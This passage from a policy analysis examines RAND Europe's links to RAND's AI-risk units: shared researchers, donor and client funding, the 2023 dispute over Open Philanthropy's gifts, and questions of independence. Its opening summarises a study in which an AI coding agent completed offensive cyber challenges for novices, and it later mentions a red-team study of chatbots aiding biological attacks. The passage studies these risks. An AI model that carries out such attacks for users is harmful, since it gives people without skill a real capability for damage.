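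A follow-up, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), got a very different result on the same challenges using Claude Code, a tool that lets Anthropic's models write and run programs themselves. The models solved every challenge, each in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers gave simple instructions that required no real knowledge of hacking and stepped in mainly when a process got stuck.

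The researchers operated the tool themselves instead of running a second trial with novices, so the claim about novices rests on how little skill the researchers had to use. The targets were also passive systems that nobody was defending. Still, the result contrasts sharply with the earlier trial, whose participants almost never completed the harder challenges, even with a chatbot's help and eight hours. The main change was that the AI carried out the attack instead of explaining it.

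Van Soest is an author of both cyber reports, which share a project number. RAND Europe therefore contributed to the work, and it now presents the follow-up as part of its own portfolio. But both summaries refer only to RAND, so it is unclear whether RAND Europe or an American unit led the project.

The other mid-2026 report, *Pooling Europe's compute* by Andersson Lipcsey and Negele, is about Europe's shortage of computing power. It examines distributed training, which lets data centres in different places train one AI model together. At the start of 2026, Europe had computing power equivalent to about 123,000 Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip, while the United States had about 1.4 million. Confirmed and likely projects would bring Europe to around 3.2 million by 2030, compared with at least 19.4 million in the United States.

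Distributed training could combine clusters that are each too small to train the most advanced models, though it does not add any chips. Power companies can also connect several medium-sized sites more easily than one enormous one, and more countries can share the benefits, which makes political agreement easier. Andersson Lipcsey and Negele recommend that the EU survey its spare grid capacity and fibre links, speed up permits and clarify how its data rules apply to training across borders.

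In their 2025 evidence to the Commission, Shamir and Negele suggested that the EU aim for about 15 per cent of the world's AI computing power by 2030. Under the newer projections, Europe would have about 14 per cent of the combined European and American total, and a smaller share of the world total, which also includes China and other countries.

Negele later co-wrote *Europe 2031*, a fictional scenario about Europe's decline in AI, which set a similar target of 15 per cent by 2031. In Jahangir's interview, Frederike Kaltheuner, an adviser to the AI Now Institute, objected that meeting it would require as much extra electricity as Germany used in 2024. Distributed training makes the electricity easier to connect, but Europe would still have to generate it. Kaltheuner also questioned the assumption that most of AI's economic value will go to whoever has the largest models.

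The summary of the report on pooling compute, like those of the cyber reports, does not name the unit responsible. CAST probably contributed to the report, since Negele led European frontier AI research there until shortly before its publication.

### Who has worked for both

Four researchers recur in these projects, but their public roles differ:

| Researcher | Role at RAND Europe | Role at TASP or CAST |
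|---|---|---|
| Sana Zakaria | Director, emerging technology and resilience | Oversaw TASP's Europe-based team |
| Afek Shamir | Analyst | Works with CAST |
| Maximilian Negele | Wrote for RAND Europe and had its email address | Led European frontier AI research at CAST until mid-2026 |
| Henri van Soest | Senior analyst, defence and security | None documented |

Zakaria and Shamir have the best-documented dual roles. *Dr Sana Zakaria*, a profile from Cambridge University's Centre for Science and Policy (CSaP), states that Zakaria oversees TASP's team in Europe and leads RAND Europe's technology hub. It uses TASP's name, so it probably predates the October 2025 merger. Zakaria may well have kept that responsibility for the European team under CAST, but RAND Europe's current description of the post does not mention it. CSaP's *Afek Shamir* is more up to date and describes Shamir as a RAND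 Europe analyst who works with both CAST and the hub.

Negele also had a well-documented connection to both. In July 2026 Negele told Jahangir about recently leaving RAND, partly to work on *Europe 2031*. The evidence that RAND Europe employed Negele is indirect and consists of the email address and the 2025 submission to the Commission.

Van Soest is the easiest to mistake for a member of CAST, having reviewed the AGI report and co-written four of the others. Van Soest's profile on the OECD's AI site lists a post in RAND Europe's defence group and a professorship at RAND's graduate school in California, but no post at CAST.

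RAND's researchers can join one another's projects without changing units, so co-writing a paper is poor evidence that two people work in the same unit. Rachel Steratore, who worked on CAST's report about protecting AI techniques, was also one of Zakaria's co-authors on a 2026 paper about mirror biology, but that paper does not show that she belongs to RAND Europe.

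## Who pays, and what independence means

CAST and RAND Europe share projects and people, but they usually fund research in different ways. RAND describes much of CAST's research as "independently initiated and supported by donors", meaning that the researchers choose the question and gifts help cover the cost. RAND Europe works largely for clients, who choose the question and pay for the research. Negele and colleagues list national governments, armed forces, AI safety institutes, charitable foundations, the EU, NATO and the UN among these clients.

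The funding statements of three reports show the difference. Gifts funded *Securing AI Model Weights*, and two British ministries commissioned the military AI study. The AGI report carries RAND Europe's name, but CAST and the Centre for Future Generations initiated it and paid for it from operating income, gifts and grants. They did not publish how much came from each.

It is not clear who paid for the Global Risk Index or the loss of control report by Somani and colleagues. RAND Europe staff worked on both, and both deal with subjects that CAST's donors support, so authorship and topic are not enough to identify who funded them.

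Both kinds of funding leave researchers open to outside pressure. A client decides what the researchers study and might not hire them again. Donors leave researchers freer to choose their questions, but only within fields the donors care about.

### The sums involved

RAND had revenue of $469.7 million in the year to September 2025, according to RAND's *How We're Funded*. US federal agencies provided about 71 per cent of it, and foundations and other contributors about 19 per cent. Non-US governments and international NGOs provided $11.8 million, or 2.5 per cent.

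RAND Europe's UK company had a turnover of £18.6 million (roughly $24 million) in the same year, according to CompanyTrack's summary of its Companies House accounts. Turnover had grown by 37 per cent in two years. The $11.8 million also covers clients in Australia and Japan, but even all of it would be only about half of RAND Europe's turnover. Some of the rest probably came from British charities on RAND's funder list, such as Wellcome and the Health Foundation, and some may be payment for work on other RAND units' projects. The comparison is rough because RAND's revenue figures exclude subcontracts.

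The same list includes 15 British public bodies, four departments of the European Commission, and the Dutch and Danish defence ministries. It covers funders that provided at least $100,000 and does not separate RAND Europe's clients from RAND's other clients.

RAND reported contributions of $96.7 million in its audited accounts for the year to September 2025, up from $32.7 million the year before. Its funding page gives a lower figure, $59.2 million, probably because the accounts count a multi-year pledge in full when the donor makes it. One unnamed donor accounted for about 68 per cent of the $51 million in pledges not yet paid. The money reserved for the Global and Emerging Risks division more than doubled, to $18.6 million.

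RAND lists Longview, Founders Pledge and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn among the division's supporters. The best documented supporter is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. Most of its money comes from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, who also run the foundation Good Ventures. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research* (2023) records the first published gift, and Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* (2023) records a larger one that autumn. The source for the latest gift in the table is an entry in a grants database, Longterm Wiki's *RAND — AI Evaluation and Testing*.

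| Date | Amount | Purpose | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | $5.5 million | Technology policy training and a research fund | Good Ventures |
| May 2023 | $10 million | Biosecurity | Politico |
| October 2023 | $10.5 million | Training, a research fund, RAND's graduate school and a China centre | Good Ventures |
| April 2024 | $2.5 million | Training and a research fund | Good Ventures |
| After July 2024 | $6 million | TASP | Open Philanthropy |
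| May 2025 | $2.5 million | The same four purposes as in October 2023 | Good Ventures |
| September 2025 | $10 million over three years | Canary, the AI-testing project | Longterm Wiki |

These gifts add up to $47 million, but the table is incomplete. US tax filings show that Good Ventures gave RAND $39.3 million in 2023 and 2024 alone, according to *The Rand Corporation* in Grantable's grants database. That is about $20 million a year, a small part of RAND's revenue but a large sum for a few research centres. Open Philanthropy let Matheny spend every gift in the table at his discretion, except the Canary money.

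### The dispute over RAND's donors

The gifts became controversial in October 2023, when Politico published *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding AI research at RAND and other think tanks. Open Philanthropy was also paying for AI fellows in Congress and federal agencies through the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic.

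Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that this network would distract lawmakers from present harms such as bias and misinformation. Raji also thought it could lead to licensing rules for advanced AI that only a few big companies could meet. Open Philanthropy's spokesperson replied that such rules would apply only to the most powerful models, and so would burden the big companies most.

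RAND staff had promoted licensing. In April 2023, the month of the first gift, Jeff Alstott of RAND emailed a detailed proposal to members of the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organisations. Alstott wrote that about 40 congressional staff had already received it, stressed that it was "not a RAND report" and asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND's spokesperson, Jeffrey Hiday, confirmed the email and said the proposal was not yet final.

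Politico reported on the subject again in December, this time covering President Biden's executive order on AI, signed that October. Senator Ted Cruz summarised the report in a letter on the Senate Commerce Committee's website (2024). He wrote that RAND staff gave the White House "substantial" written drafts, particularly for section 4, which required developers of powerful models to report their training and safety tests to the government. RAND's spokesperson, however, described the contribution as initial recommendations for some provisions. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

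Congress also asked questions, though not always about RAND. Just before the December report, six leaders of the House science committee, three from each party, wrote to NIST, the US standards agency, about its plans to fund AI safety research. They complained that the field's findings were "often self-referential" and urged NIST to award the money transparently. The press release from Rep. Valerie Foushee's office, *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research* (2023), does not mention RAND.

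Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate committee, questioned RAND in a September 2024 letter. He asked Matheny to explain RAND's part in the order, identify the staff involved and list RAND's federal funding for work on AI and misinformation. Cruz pointed out that the order included all six recommendations from Alstott's Senate testimony a month earlier. He also described Matheny as a member of the Horizon Institute's board and of the trust that oversees Anthropic, but Matheny had left the trust in December 2023. Anthropic said he left to avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work.

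Other parts of the letter are weaker. Cruz called Open Philanthropy the charitable arm of the AI companies, although its money came mainly from Moskovitz and Tuna. Cruz also linked the order to alleged censorship of social media, citing RAND's misinformation research for the Department of Homeland Security. That complaint concerns a government client and has no obvious connection to the AI donors.

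### What the donors could influence

The critics' best argument is that a donor who chooses people with similar concerns doesn't need to tell them what to write. Open Philanthropy gave RAND money partly because it admired Matheny's earlier work, according to Good Ventures, and then let Matheny decide how to use it. The money still pays for more research on catastrophic risks and more experts to advise officials, and some of those experts help draft the rules.

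Alstott's email raises a separate problem. RAND relies on review and disclosure to keep its research independent, but a proposal that is not a RAND publication can reach dozens of congressional staff without either.

Hiday told Politico that "strict guidelines" prevent funders from influencing RAND's analysis, and that Open Philanthropy's money had not affected its recommendations about long-term AI risks. RAND had checked Matheny's position at Anthropic for conflicts of interest and regarded him as a "financially disinterested trustee". Hiday argued that researchers could study catastrophic risks and present harms at the same time.

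Negele and colleagues include RAND's formal rules in the AGI report. RAND reviews the quality of its research publications, screens projects for conflicts of interest, requires staff to disclose them and names the funders of published research. Its clients and donors have "no influence over research findings or recommendations".

If RAND follows these rules, they are a good answer to the charge that donors buy conclusions. RAND's red-team study of chatbots and biological attacks supports that answer. Gifts helped pay for the study, but it found no significant benefit to the attackers, a result that donors worried about AI catastrophes had little reason to want. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* similarly cautions that ties to Matheny's previous think tank do not prove that its donors dictated his opinions in government.

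However, the rule on donors covers findings and recommendations but not the choice of subjects, so donors can influence which risks RAND studies without breaking the rule.

### Three senses of "independent"

RAND Europe describes itself as both an "independent" research organisation and the European arm of RAND. Both descriptions can be true only if "independent" means independent of clients, governments and political parties. RAND Europe is not legally independent of RAND, which controls all three of its legal entities.

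RAND Europe has its own clients, but it has needed its parent's support. The UK company's liabilities exceeded its assets by about £3.1 million in September 2023. The next month it issued new shares, and a year later its assets exceeded its liabilities by £2.8 million, according to Endole's summary of the Companies House accounts. RAND is the only shareholder, so it evidently provided the capital, either in cash or by converting debt into shares. In September 2025, RAND also had about $1.2 million set aside as security for a credit line connected with RAND Europe.

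RAND Europe also seeks private money. Through its Partners Network, it invites businesses and nonprofits to commission a published paper or support a research project or centre, and it names its partners on its website. The private sector still provides a small part of RAND's revenue, $2.9 million in the year to September 2025. Private-sector clients that year included Microsoft's Dutch business.

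Intellectual independence is the hardest kind to judge from outside. RAND's rules on donors apply equally to clients, but clients are often closer to the work. For example, the British ministries helped Black and colleagues revise the framework of the military AI study. This probably made the study more useful to the ministries, and it let them influence how the team defined the problem. Donors to a general research fund would not normally have that opportunity.

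Organisations also disagree about which funding threatens independence. The Centre for Future Generations, RAND's partner on the AGI report, refuses funding that could compromise its independence, including "primary support from governments". RAND gets 71 per cent of its revenue from US federal agencies, so it would not meet that standard. RAND's critics in 2023 were worried about funding from philanthropists, who are among the Centre's main supporters.

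### Whether the criticism reaches RAND Europe

The 2023 criticism was about Washington. RAND Europe is not named as a recipient of any of the published gifts and had no known part in the executive order. The criticism therefore does not apply to the military AI study or the trial of AI in cyberattacks, where the relevant concern is a government client's influence.

The AGI report is different because CAST did the research partly with donors' money and the report recommends that Europe's leaders treat AGI as a central strategic concern. Critics who think donors have pushed catastrophic or speculative risks up the agenda in Washington could make the same complaint about Brussels. They could also make it about the advice on computing power that Shamir and Negele gave the European Commission under RAND Europe's name, because the two did that work in TASP, which received $6 million from Open Philanthropy.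 Neither case is evidence that a donor influenced the content of the report or the advice.

Who paid for the work determines the independence of the Global Risk Index, the loss of control report and the Paris workshop on biosecurity. RAND Europe and CAST may share more funders if they plan their fundraising for frontier AI research together.

### A US parent and European governments

It is unclear whether RAND's ownership of RAND Europe matters to European governments that want their own advice on AI. It would matter most where European and American interests differ, such as how far Europe should reduce its dependence on American models or use ASML's chip-making machines as leverage. A report urging Europe to resist American pressure could be awkward for an organisation that earns most of its money from the US government.

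Negele and colleagues warn in their report that European policymakers often depend on outside sources. RAND Europe is arguably one of those sources because it is American-owned, even if its authors work in Europe. Yet Negele and colleagues also urge Europe to protect its sovereignty, which one would not expect from an organisation that simply promoted American interests.

RAND's recent funders include European security bodies such as the Dutch counterterrorism coordinator and the European Commission's department for defence industry and space. American ownership evidently does not rule RAND out for sensitive work, but these contracts do not show whether European governments would rely on it for advice about the United States.
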